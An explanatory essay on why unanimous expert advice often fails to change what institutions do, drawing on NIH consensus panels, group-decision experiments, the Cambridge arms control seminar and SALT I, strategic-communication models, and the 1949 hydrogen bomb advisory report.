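# Why expert consensus in small advisory groups often fails to change what institutions do

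## What it takes for expert agreement to become practice

Governments, hospitals, armies and companies often put a technical question to a small group of specialists, who often agree on an answer, but the institution's staff may hardly change what they do. For example, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US federal agency for medical research, convened a panel that recommended a coronary angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, for every patient on a first hospital admission with unstable angina, a dangerous form of chest pain. The panel's agreement was complete by design. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, an article on panel methods, describes how NIH panellists heard two days of testimony and then withdrew to settle a statement that all of them could support. Yet *Effectiveness Research and Changing Physician Practice Patterns*, by the physician Harold Sox, reports that in the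 hospitals researchers sampled, 29% of such patients had the test in the year before the panel's conference and 24% in the year that began nine months after it.

Political scientists have studied the gap between expert agreement and practice in treaty-making, medical researchers in hospitals, and students of "knowledge utilisation" in government departments. These fields use different terms, so we define ours here. An advisory group is a small body of specialists that can recommend action but cannot order it. Consensus is unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement among its members on a recommendation, and it may still be wrong. Adoption is the institution's formal acceptance of the recommendation in a decision, policy or rule. Practice is what the staff do, as shown by records or observation rather than policy documents. Doctrine is a shared account of what an organisation should do in a class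 of situations, and why. The reasons matter because they give staff who accept the doctrine grounds to keep following it after they receive an order that contradicts it.

### Five steps and some arithmetic

For advice to end up as practice, five things have to happen:

1. The group agrees on something specific. "Improve cardiac care" gives nobody anything to do, whereas the angina recommendation named a test, a kind of patient and a moment.
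2. The advice reaches someone with the authority to act on it.
3. That person accepts it, and intends to carry it out as well as to cite it.
4. Someone writes it into rules, budgets or plans, so that it outlasts the meeting and perhaps the leader.
5. Staff carry it out on ordinary days, alongside everything else they have to do.

Adoption happens at steps 3 and 4, and practice changes only at step 5. Organisation scholars call a lasting gap between formal policy and practice "decoupling". *The Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry et al.) describes several older scales that also tie the use of research to stages in a decision.

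Suppose each of the five steps succeeds for 80% of recommendations, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Then $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of recommendations get all the way through. The 80% figure is invented, but the example shows how an institution can do fairly well at every step and still lose about two recommendations in three. For half to get through, each step would have to succeed about 87% of the time.

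By the same calculation, improving the weakest step helps most. If four steps each succeed 95% of the time and the fifth succeeds 20% of the time, about 16% of recommendations get through all five. Making the four strong steps perfect would raise that only to 20%, while raising the weak step to 40% would double it to about 33%.

In practice, the steps depend on one another, which can raise or lower the share of recommendations that get through all of them. A crisis or a determined chief executive raises the odds at several steps at once. Suppose half of all recommendations arrive in a crisis, when each step succeeds 95% of the time, and half in quiet periods, when each succeeds 65% of the time. The average at every step is still 80%, but about 44% of recommendations now reach practice, most of them from the crisis half.

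Making one step more likely to succeed can also make a later step more likely to fail. Members who cannot agree on a precise text may agree on a vague one that any leader can accept but staff cannot follow. If the vaguer wording raises the rate of agreement from 80% to 100% but cuts the rate of execution from 80% to 40%, the overall share falls from 33% to about 20%. Advisers also trim what they expect the leader to refuse, and leaders refuse what they expect staff to ignore, so a recommendation can fail at step 1 because of a problem expected at step 5. Multiplying the rates still gives the overall share in all these situations, provided that each rate is measured only among recommendations that have reached that step. Institutions seldom keep the records needed to calculate those rates.

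### When officials turn to experts

The political scientist Peter Haas, in *Introduction* (1992), which opened a special issue of *International Organization*, asked how governments that do not understand a technical problem work out what they want. Part of his answer was the epistemic community, which he defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, and beliefs about what causes the problems in their field and hence which policies would help. They also share their own criteria for judging what counts as sound knowledge, and a policy aim of applying their competence to a set of problems in the belief that human welfare will gain.

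A group needs all four features to be an epistemic community. On this account, economists as a whole are a profession because they lack a shared normative commitment, but Keynesians could be an epistemic community. Haas also distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they would respond if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would stay. This test is demanding, and an outsider can hardly apply it before such anomalies appear.

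An epistemic community is usually wider than an advisory group, and a panel may draw its members from one such community or from several. Ten specialists who already share causal beliefs and tests of validity will agree more easily than ten who do not, so an official learns less from their agreement.

Haas expects these networks to have influence when officials are uncertain about how a physical or social process works, such as the chemistry of the ozone layer, or about what would follow from interfering with it. He does not mean uncertainty about a rival's intentions. Officials do not always notice that they lack this knowledge, and it often takes a crisis or shock to break their habits and send them looking for help. A shock can also leave leaders unsure which course serves their own political interests, which gives them less reason to resist advice.

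It is less clear what happens once decision makers ask for advice. Haas describes two schools of thought that his contributors drew on. Organisation theorists assume that decision makers will defer to anyone who can give credible technical advice. Writers on politics assume that leaders will defer only to advice that serves ends they already had or helps them widen a coalition. Haas allows for both, and describes officials who consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen and who can point to the experts if it goes wrong. This is the symbolic use of expertise, which means consulting experts to make a decision look sound, whether or not their advice affects it. Outsiders can easily mistake it for success at step 3. But Haas adds that experts consulted for show sometimes change the policy in ways the leader had not planned.

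Access is the other condition. Training, prestige and a reputation for expertise give specialists access to officials, but Haas thinks that lasting influence also requires posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, and that whether governments apply agreed knowledge depends on the experts' ability to gain and exercise bureaucratic power. In the five steps, whether advice gets past step 2 depends on access, while uncertainty helps at step 3 and posts inside the bureaucracy help at step 4. Haas says little about step 5, since his main subject is how governments come to coordinate their policies.

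Even within that subject, the claim is limited. Haas concedes that earlier studies had found scientists to have only a slight and passing influence on American policy. G. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the special issue, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War and concluded that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict.

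### Two worlds, or slow influence

In 1979 Nathan Caplan, an American social psychologist, attributed the problem to the relationship between researchers and officials. His "two communities" account treats them as separate cultures with different values, paths to promotion and professional languages. A researcher benefits from a carefully qualified finding that takes three years, while an official may need a usable one by the end of the week. On this view, advice fails mostly at steps 2 and 3, and the remedy is people who can work in both communities, such as Haas's experts with ministry posts.

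The angina case fits Caplan's two-communities theory less well, because medical experts were advising doctors. A defender could reply that NIH panels favoured research experts, and that researchers and doctors on a busy ward also belong to separate communities. That may be true, but if any difference in daily work creates two communities, the theory can explain every failure after the fact without predicting any of them.

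Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social research, doubted that advice works mainly through single decisions. In a 1977 article on what she called the enlightenment function of research, she argued that officials use research mainly to understand a problem and less often to find a solution. Conaway, recommending the article to readers in education, thinks this "conceptual" use is probably far more common than the "instrumental" kind, in which a policy maker reads a report and bases a decision on it. Haas's account is partly consistent with hers, since the experts he describes may change how a government sees its interests before anyone drafts a policy.

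If Weiss is right, counting the recommendations that pass all five steps understates what advisers achieve. A minister may reject a panel's proposal but, five years later, describe the next problem in the panel's terms without remembering where the terms came from.

Almost any failed recommendation can be defended as having had a slow influence on how people think. Landry et al. report the criticism that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories, which limits their validity as measures. The National Academies' *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) calls "use" elusive, and gives the example of a psychologist at an intelligence agency and an economist designing a school experiment, who use evidence in quite different ways. To count as a finding, a claim of slow influence should therefore specify which idea changed, who came to hold it, and roughly when.

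### Three cautions about the cases

Famous failures are a biased sample. Warnings that leaders ignored before a disaster lead to inquiries and books, while ignored warnings that no disaster followed get little attention, as does good advice that an institution accepted without dispute. The famous cases can therefore show how a step fails, but not how often. Research on epistemic communities has also been selective. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of it had been limited to groups of scientists and to single cases. Haas had originally called for a better approach, comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and the years before, during and after its activity.

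The institution may also have been right to refuse. Haas says that the knowledge epistemic communities supply is agreed upon but not necessarily true, and that he is concerned with their influence, not the correctness of their advice. Medicine has many examples of experts agreeing on something that turned out to be wrong. Sox mentions gastric freezing (chilling the stomach to treat ulcers) and the Halsted radical mastectomy, which both had eminent backers and which doctors have since given up. Haas also cites Stephen Van Evera's study of the faith in offensive warfare before 1914 among works on shared beliefs with grave unintended consequences. A leader may know something that the panel does not, or may be responsible for consequences that nobody asked the panel to consider. It is fair to judge a refusal by what the leader could have known at the time. A later disaster is some evidence that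 the refusal was unreasonable, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

Practice can also move towards a panel's recommendation by coincidence. Another NIH panel recommended a trial of labour, meaning an attempt at vaginal birth, for low-risk women who had previously had a Caesarean section. The share of these women who attempted vaginal birth was 6% in the first year the researchers checked, 11% in the second, which ended at the conference, and 29% in the year that began nine months later. Sox reports that the conference had no measurable effect, because the rise was under way before the panel met.

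The two earlier measurements are too few to show how much of the change was due to the panel, because they fit two reasonable projections of what would have happened without it. If the earlier rise had continued in a straight line, the final figure would have been about 20%, allowing for the longer gap before the last measurement, and the conference could account for the other nine points. If the rise had continued at a constant percentage rate, the final figure would have been about 32%, leaving no increase to attribute to the conference.

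Sox also describes how the physician Harvey Fineberg tried to set standards for such claims. Fineberg asked whether a trend already existed, whether doctors knew of the research, whether its results implied a change in practice, and whether the change came after publication. He applied these questions to 28 studies of whether clinical research had altered what doctors do. Only ten could be analysed, because the rest had results with no clear implication for practice or lacked figures on practice before and after. Two of the ten contained strong evidence that the research had made a difference. The other eight do not prove that research had no effect, since doctors may hear of a result at meetings long before it is published, and a change prompted by the research would then look like an existing trend.

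## How a small group comes to agree, and the Cambridge arms control seminar

A unanimous recommendation deserves more weight if ten people tested the claim separately than if all ten already believed it when they arrived, though the two cases look the same from outside. Suppose each of ten members has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they judge independently, a unanimous right answer is $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely as a unanimous wrong one. If they all learned the subject from the same teacher and the same data, and so always give the same answer, that answer is only 1.5 times as likely to be right as wrong, and a leader learns no more from all ten than from one.

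Real panels fall somewhere between these cases, and whoever picks the members largely decides where. A chair who needs a text within days has good reason to invite people who already think alike.

Members can also agree on a sentence while disagreeing about what it requires. An engineer who wants to move missiles onto submarines and a general who wants more missiles can both sign a paper calling for "a stable deterrent". Their disagreement comes back when someone has to draw up a budget, after the panel has finished its work.

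### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion should make up for partial knowledge, since members can tell one another what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether it does. Students at Miami University in Ohio met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral. B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral. A separate sample of people had rated the points, so A was the best candidate by a standard the groups did not set.

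In the first condition every member read everything. In the second, each member's sheet listed all four of A's faults but only two of A's eight good points, a different two for each member. For B, each sheet listed all four good points and one fault, a different one for each member. The group as a whole still had every fact, and the researchers warned members that their colleagues might have read something different. In the third condition they hid A's strengths in the same way, but half the sheets in each group favoured B and half favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this split to lead members to share more facts.

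| What members read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial sheets favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial sheets, half favouring B and half C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Splitting the group between candidates B and C did not help candidate A. Seven of the 38 groups with partial sheets chose A, and all seven happened to have at least two members who preferred A before the discussion. Across the three conditions, the candidate with the most initial support nearly always won, including in 24 of the 25 groups that started with a three-to-one majority.

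Discussion made the error a little worse, with B's support among members rising from 61% to 75% in the second condition. In both conditions with partial sheets, members afterwards remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read on their own sheets.

Simple counting accounts for part of this. Suppose anyone who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four members know then has a $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. In the second condition, the group would hear on average 2.4 of A's eight good points and 3.0 of A's four faults, but 3.0 of B's four good points and only 1.2 of B's faults. B would sound better even if nobody argued for a favourite. Stasser and Titus thought that people do argue for their favourites, and recall the supporting facts more easily.

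Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts that favour the best option are scattered among a group's members, so that no single member knows them all. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, pooled 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

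Most of a group's discussion may also have no effect on the quality of its decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that every member had, but the quality of the decision depended only on how many of the unshared facts came up.

It's less clear how far this applies to specialists. The students in the 1985 experiment were earning course credit, and no candidate was going to take office. Experts with reputations at stake might search harder for missing facts, or they might be more reluctant to raise an awkward one in front of colleagues they'll see again.

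Stasser and Stewart suggested in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992) that groups may overlook less information when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Advisory groups more often face questions of judgement. Nuclear strategists faced an extreme case of this, since nobody could test their theories of nuclear war in practice.

### The seminar and what its members agreed on

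In 1960 specialists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began meeting as the Joint Arms Control Seminar. Harvard Kennedy School, in a history of its own nuclear work, names the economist Thomas Schelling as a participant and credits the seminar with some of the founding ideas of arms control.

A summer study in Cambridge the same year drew participants from the same circle. The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) lists attendees including Schelling and his collaborator Morton Halperin, the engineer Jerome Wiesner, the physicists Hans Bethe, Bernard Feld and Victor Weisskopf, the lawyer Louis Sohn, and the strategists Donald Brennan and Henry Rowen.

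The seminar lasted for over a decade and came to cover more subjects. The archive at Cold Spring Harbor files MIT and Harvard University's *Joint Arms Control Seminar Minutes (Meselson)* under the Vietnam War.

Disarmament campaigners wanted to know how to get rid of nuclear weapons. The arms controllers assumed that both sides would keep them for a long time, and studied which weapons, in what positions, would make war less likely. Halperin explained the core of their answer to students in a talk that The Harvard Crimson (1961) covered.

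Halperin began with the case of a missile from country B hitting country A by mistake. Even if A knows it was a mistake, it also knows that B will expect retaliation and may attack first to prevent it. A therefore has reason to attack at once, which would start a war that neither government wanted. Halperin's remedy was forces that an enemy could not destroy and that did not have to react quickly. If each side could survive an attack, and knew that the other could too, neither would need to hurry. He thought this was probably safer than total disarmament.

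Members agreed less consistently beyond this core. Henry Kissinger, then associate director of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, had told a television audience two months earlier that America must have the courage to continue the arms race if it could not get an agreement. Paisner (1961) also quotes him warning that careless disarmament would end in surrender to the Communists.

*Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' journal *Daedalus*, was the field's first showpiece and contained the same spread of opinion. Wiesner wrote the foreword, and the contributors included Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who spent decades talking to Soviet scientists, but also Edward Teller, a champion of the hydrogen bomb, and Herman Kahn, who later supported missile defence when most of his colleagues opposed it.

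The consensus covered how to pose the problem and a few measures, mainly protecting the weapons a country would retaliate with, preventing accidents and negotiating with the adversary. It did not cover how many weapons were enough or which new ones to forgo.

### How the ideas reached Washington and Moscow

Print was the most visible route. The political scientist Emanuel Adler notes in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) that the enlarged book version of the Daedalus issue sold out a printing of 20,000 copies, which was unheard of for such a specialised work. Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* also came out of the summer study.

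Some members did not depend on readers for influence, because they already had access to government. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who held posts in the State Department and the Pentagon, told Harvard Kennedy School that "the clearest way of carrying an idea into a government is inside a skull." Bethe and Wiesner sat on the first President's Science Advisory Committee under Eisenhower, and Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that Schelling's outlook had spread remarkably widely among the administration's civilian leaders. Kissinger ran Nixon's National Security Council, and according to a later Harvard Crimson article, Halperin joined him there in 1969 as a part-time consultant.

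The same history traces the hotline between the White House and the Kremlin to Schelling's ideas about adversaries who have to cooperate. Washington and Moscow opened it after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and exchanged 20 messages over it during the Six-Day War of 1967. In this case the advice was put into practice. But the school is praising its own founders, and after the crisis many people besides Schelling could see that the two leaders needed a faster way to talk.

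Soviet officials were harder to reach. According to *RG XXI-B*, an archival guide from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Doty won Ford Foundation money in 1963 for a joint Soviet-American study group, which he chaired until 1975. He made 42 trips to Russia in all. Adler cites analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US Air Force, who found in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in the technical approach to arms control. Other observers noticed a change after the Cuban missile crisis.

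The theory did not win over the American officer corps either. Adler quotes the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who says it sounded odd to most senior officers. If having vulnerable missiles makes a country more likely to launch them, then Americans should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles at all, an idea that seemed strange to the people who drew up nuclear war plans. By the same logic, Americans should perhaps leave their own cities undefended, even if a defence became possible.

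### Strategic stability in numbers

Strategic stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis or after a false alarm. It depends partly on the exchange rate, which is the number of enemy missiles an attacker can expect to destroy for each missile it fires.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in 1,000 silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires at all 1,000 silos uses all its missiles to destroy 800, and the victim has 200 left. Any smaller attack also leaves the attacker behind. For example, firing 500 missiles destroys 400, which leaves the attacker with 500 against 600.

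If each missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker needs only 334 missiles to aim one warhead at every silo. It still destroys 800 missiles, but it keeps 666 against the victim's 200. In general, a missile with $n$ warheads, each with a probability $p$ of destroying its target, destroys $np$ enemy missiles on average. Striking first worsens the attacker's relative position when $np$ is below 1 and improves it when $np$ is above 1. Here the added warheads raise $np$ from 0.8 to 2.4 without either side building more missiles.

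Both sides can do this calculation, so each knows that the other would also gain by striking first. Multiple warheads therefore bring back the pressure to strike quickly that Halperin wanted to remove.

The 200 surviving missiles would still carry 600 warheads, enough to wreck any country, and submarines would add more. A sane leader would not start a war to end it with 666 missiles against the enemy's 200. The theorists worried about a leader who has concluded that war is coming anyway, and who would rather absorb 600 warheads than the 3,000 that the enemy could send if it fired first. No one knows how often leaders think like this, and much of the later argument about stability depended on that question.

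By the same calculation, a modest missile defence is most useful to the side that strikes first, a result many people found perverse. Suppose one side has 500 interceptors and each stops one warhead. They would be nearly useless against a full attack of 3,000 warheads, because 2,500 would get through. But if that side struck first and left its rival with 600 warheads, only 100 would get through. A rival who sees such a defence being built therefore has reason to fear an attack.

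### What the 1972 agreements limited

A government that followed this reasoning would try to limit both missile defences and the number of warheads on each missile. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to the first but not the second.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites, which ruled out protecting its whole territory. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes the companion agreement on offensive weapons, also part of SALT I. The agreement froze land-based launchers for five years at a little over 1,000 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and capped launchers on submarines. Both sides remained free to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile. The Nixon administration was counting on this freedom, and expected to have about 3,200 such warheads when the agreement expired in 1977.

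Combining a freeze on launchers with additional warheads is worrying because the number of silos stays fixed, while each added warhead lets an attacker target more of them with the same missiles.

According to Cameron, the 1972 agreements fitted Schelling's vision well, and Schelling objected to what came after. In 1985 he complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators haggled over numbers of weapons and neglected accuracy, speed and the number of warheads available for each target.

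Members of the seminar had expressed greater pessimism earlier. Burns (1974), in *Professors Predict Strong Likelihood Of a Nuclear War*, describes a public meeting where Schelling and four colleagues from the seminar said nuclear war was likely within 25 years unless the superpowers abandoned the arms race. They made this forecast two years after the treaty that supposedly embodied their ideas. The 25 years passed without a nuclear war, but the forecast is hard to judge because the Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime.

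Cameron thinks the search for stability cannot explain the agreements, and that leaders were using arms control for other purposes. Moscow and Washington both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany and other countries. Nixon also faced pressure at home, where opposition to the Vietnam War had spread to military spending in general. In August 1969 his missile defence programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. By late 1970 his talks with Hanoi, Moscow and Beijing had produced little, so the White House sped up the arms negotiations to have something to show.

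On this reading, it makes sense that the agreements did not limit warheads. American allies had long heard that the United States would defend them because its forces were superior. Once the Soviet Union had caught up in launchers, the remaining American lead was in technology, and Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, insisted on keeping it. Keeping that lead also helped to reconcile conservatives to the agreements.

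Nixon nevertheless borrowed the arms controllers' language. He told Congress that the accords reduced fear by reducing its causes, while in private he thought only American strength kept the world from going communist. Nixon himself, at least, seems to have used expertise symbolically.

### Did the experts create arms control?

Adler gives the experts a much larger role. Writing in the special issue that Haas introduced, he treats the arms controllers as an epistemic community in Haas's sense, made up of several factions that shared common ground against their rivals. He starts from the fact that no leader had experience of a nuclear war. Leaders had to base their expectations of such a war, and of attempts to control it, on theories and models, which this community supplied.

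Adler describes what followed as a kind of evolution. The American government selected some of the many ideas in circulation as the basis for negotiating. Officials kept these ideas in policy, and the experts' contacts carried them to the Soviet Union. The two governments eventually wrote them into the ABM Treaty. On this account, a national group of experts changed what two governments thought they were negotiating about. Much of the change Adler calls the practice of arms control is adoption, as defined earlier.

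The treaty is some evidence for his view. Politicians are unlikely to think of giving up the defence of their own cities by themselves, and the idea conflicts with ordinary military instinct, so somebody had to make it respectable. The experts were also unusually united in public during the Senate fight over missile defence. Kahn, who supported the system, estimated that about 90% of the scientists who normally spoke up on such matters opposed it.

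Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, argues in *Strange Stability* (2025) that these early promoters of stability claimed an objectivity they did not have, and that their logic kept the arms race going to the benefit of the military-industrial complex.

He told the Harvard Gazette, in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, that strategists were talking about protecting retaliatory weapons before they talked about stability, so they cannot have deduced the policy from the theory. They then applied the theory flexibly, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons. They always concluded that the country needed more research and development. They also always judged disarmament, which would have closed the laboratories, to be destabilising, because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage.

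In an extract from the book, Wilson traces the vocabulary further back. "Deterrence" was a term from criminology, and he finds its first use in the nuclear debate in a 1951 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, who had run the Justice Department's criminal division. In the speech, McMahon called for thousands of atomic weapons. "Stability" was also a metaphor from fields unrelated to strategy.

The argument from vocabulary is weaker than the argument from timing. Scientists often borrow metaphors, and a borrowed word can still describe something real. But people also often act sensibly before anyone works out the theory behind their actions, so a theory that comes later is not necessarily an excuse.

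Wilson's evidence about money and drafts is harder to dismiss. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a favourable essay on Wilson's book by a technology policy researcher, retells the story of Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin. Their 1968 article in *Scientific American* made them models of the independent scientist who speaks out against a weapon. According to Wilson, they had submitted a draft supporting the weapon, and the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. Both also had contracts with weapons makers, which later scientists who admired their example did not know about. If two of the most prominent critics arrived at their position this way, the public unanimity of 1969 is weaker evidence of what physicists had independently concluded.

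Other reactions to the book are mixed. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* calls it eye-opening and stresses that the scientists who warned the public also had a financial incentive to escalate the arms race. A review in *Foreign Affairs* seems less favorable on one point. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a digest of policy writing, the reviewer argues that the scientists gave officials a useful framework but influenced nuclear decisions less than people commonly believe. That would count against Adler's claim that the experts created arms control as much as Wilson's claim that they kept the arms race alive.

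### Evidence that would separate the accounts

The silo arithmetic comes out the same whether or not a weapons maker pays the adviser, but an adviser's interests could affect which of its implications he or she pressed. Submarines and hardened silos had to be built, whereas a ban on multiple warheads meant not developing a weapon. The governments built the submarines and silos and never got the ban, as Wilson would predict. But the worried allies and Senate votes that Cameron describes would produce the same pattern even if the advisers' contracts had no effect.

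Wilson also has to explain why so many advisers opposed missile defence, a very large weapons programme. According to Matias, Wilson's answer is a "doctrine of development without deployment", under which an expert could oppose deploying a weapon while supporting research on it, and so keep both a public reputation and a contract. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both support for a weapon and opposition to it now count as evidence for the theory.

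The advisers' positions on research would be a better test. Wilson's account would be weakened if those with weapons contracts pressed for a ban on testing multiple warheads despite the harm to their own laboratories. It would be strengthened if they repeatedly objected to deployment but never to development. It would also help to compare them with advisers who had no such contracts. If the two groups gave the same advice, money explains little of it.

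Adler needs evidence that the ideas led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done, and the Soviet side is the best place to look. But he lists several other motives Soviet leaders had for signing. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal recognition as equals, and hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. In Cameron's account, too, the Soviets wanted the talks to limit advanced American defences, and a government can want that without knowing about strategic stability.

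But the Soviet Union had its own missile defence, which it had first paraded in 1964. A government that had accepted the experts' reasoning would have come to see its own system as a danger, because of what it might lead the Americans to do, whereas one that only feared American technology would have given up its system reluctantly, in exchange for stopping the American one. Soviet records of how officials argued about the system before 1972 would therefore be better evidence for Adler's case than American memoirs.

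## How decision makers weigh and overrule unanimous advice

Wilson suspects that weapons contracts shaped what the arms controllers told Washington. Even without such suspicions, leaders can have reason to discount advice simply because the experts want a somewhat different outcome from the one the leader would choose with the same knowledge. For example, a panel of cardiologists may sincerely believe that heart disease deserves more of the health budget than the minister would give it. The minister can't check their figures, so has to decide how much to believe.

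### What a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the simplest version, only the panel knows $m$, the best budget share by the minister's own standards, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the minister chooses a share $y$, the minister's loss is $(y-m)^2$ and the panel's is $(y-m-b)^2$, so the panel always wants a share $b$ higher than the minister's ideal. Both sides know $b$, and the panel faces no penalty for exaggerating.

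Suppose $b$ is 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the minister believed any figure the panel named, its members would add ten points to the truth. If the minister subtracted ten to correct for this, they would add twenty. The minister therefore can't trust an exact figure, but the panel can still credibly tell the minister which of several ranges the truth falls in.

With $b = 0.1$ there are two ranges, below 0.3 and above it. A minister who hears "below" spends 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" spends 0.65. If the truth is exactly 0.3, the panel wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so its members don't mind which message they send. They prefer 0.15 if the truth is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so it is in their interest to report the right range.

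The same condition must hold at every boundary, which makes each range $4b$ wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width $w$, then $N$ ranges have a total width of $Nw + 2N(N-1)b$, which must equal 1. Since $w$ must be positive, $2N(N-1)b$ must be below 1. The largest whole number $N$ that satisfies this is the greatest number of distinct messages the panel can convey.

| Bias $b$ | Most messages | Boundaries between ranges | Share of the minister's expected loss that the advice removes |
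|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0% |

When the panel's bias is $b = 0.25$, two possible messages ($N = 2$) make $2N(N-1)b$ exactly 1, which just fails the test because the value must be below 1. The panel then has no way to tell the minister anything, even if it knows the exact answer. Unanimity doesn't help, because eight experts with the same knowledge and the same bias would all send the same message.

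Advice is less informative when it fits the adviser's known bias. When cardiologists ask for a lot of money, their actual need could fall anywhere in a wide range, so the minister learns little about it. A modest request narrows that range. For the same reason, advice that goes against the adviser's known preference deserves more weight, as when missile engineers oppose a missile.

In the model, $b$ represents a difference in aims, which need not be the experts' fault. Lecture slides from Columbia University put the bias in the receiver's preferences in the same example, and the mathematics works the same way. A minister who cares mainly about the next election may have aims that differ from the public's, and will lose just as much information as if the experts were biased.

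Real advisers can also make their advice credible in ways the model omits. They can show data that the minister's staff can check, or risk a reputation they will need next year. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare contrasts the model with a job interview, where every applicant claims to be a good employee and only a costly signal would be credible. When interests match completely, people can talk freely and be believed.

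### How many opinions eight experts are worth

Even experts with no bias at all may have made the same mistake. The earlier example of ten panel members covered the two extremes, in which they judge independently or always give the same answer. For cases in between, suppose each expert makes a numerical estimate, the estimates are equally reliable, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $r$. The average of $n$ such estimates is then as accurate as the average of

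$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Eight experts with $r = 0.5$ are worth $8/4.5$, or about 1.8. Recruiting more of the same kind hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 2. Replacing one of the eight with an equally good outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.75, provided that the leader gave the outsider's view its proper extra weight.

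The formula describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to how much weight to give a vote. It also needs a value for $r$, which a leader can't calculate from a single recommendation. The leader has to guess it from clues, such as whether the members trained together, relied on the same dataset, or heard the chair's opinion before forming their own.

Unanimous advice deserves less weight when the experts' errors are correlated, but experts can also agree because the evidence is clear and they have all read it correctly. A leader who dislikes the advice can abuse the concern about correlated errors by calling any agreement groupthink.

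### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as existing bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

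The members of the General Advisory Committee were not opposed to nuclear weapons as such. Their 1949 report also recommended high-priority studies of how to produce more bomb material, as well as more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The members first assessed the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "super", on technical grounds. Theory could not settle whether a design would work, so somebody would have to build and test one. They nevertheless thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its explosive power.

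None of the eight members would endorse developing it with high priority. They all hoped the country could avoid building it and agreed that it would be wrong at that moment to commit to an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly to renounce it.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, signed an annex saying that the United States should never produce the weapon. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective answer to a Soviet version of it. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate annex that condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country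 that broke the pledge.

The agreement also depended on who attended. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a large effort but could not conclude that the country should refrain from one.

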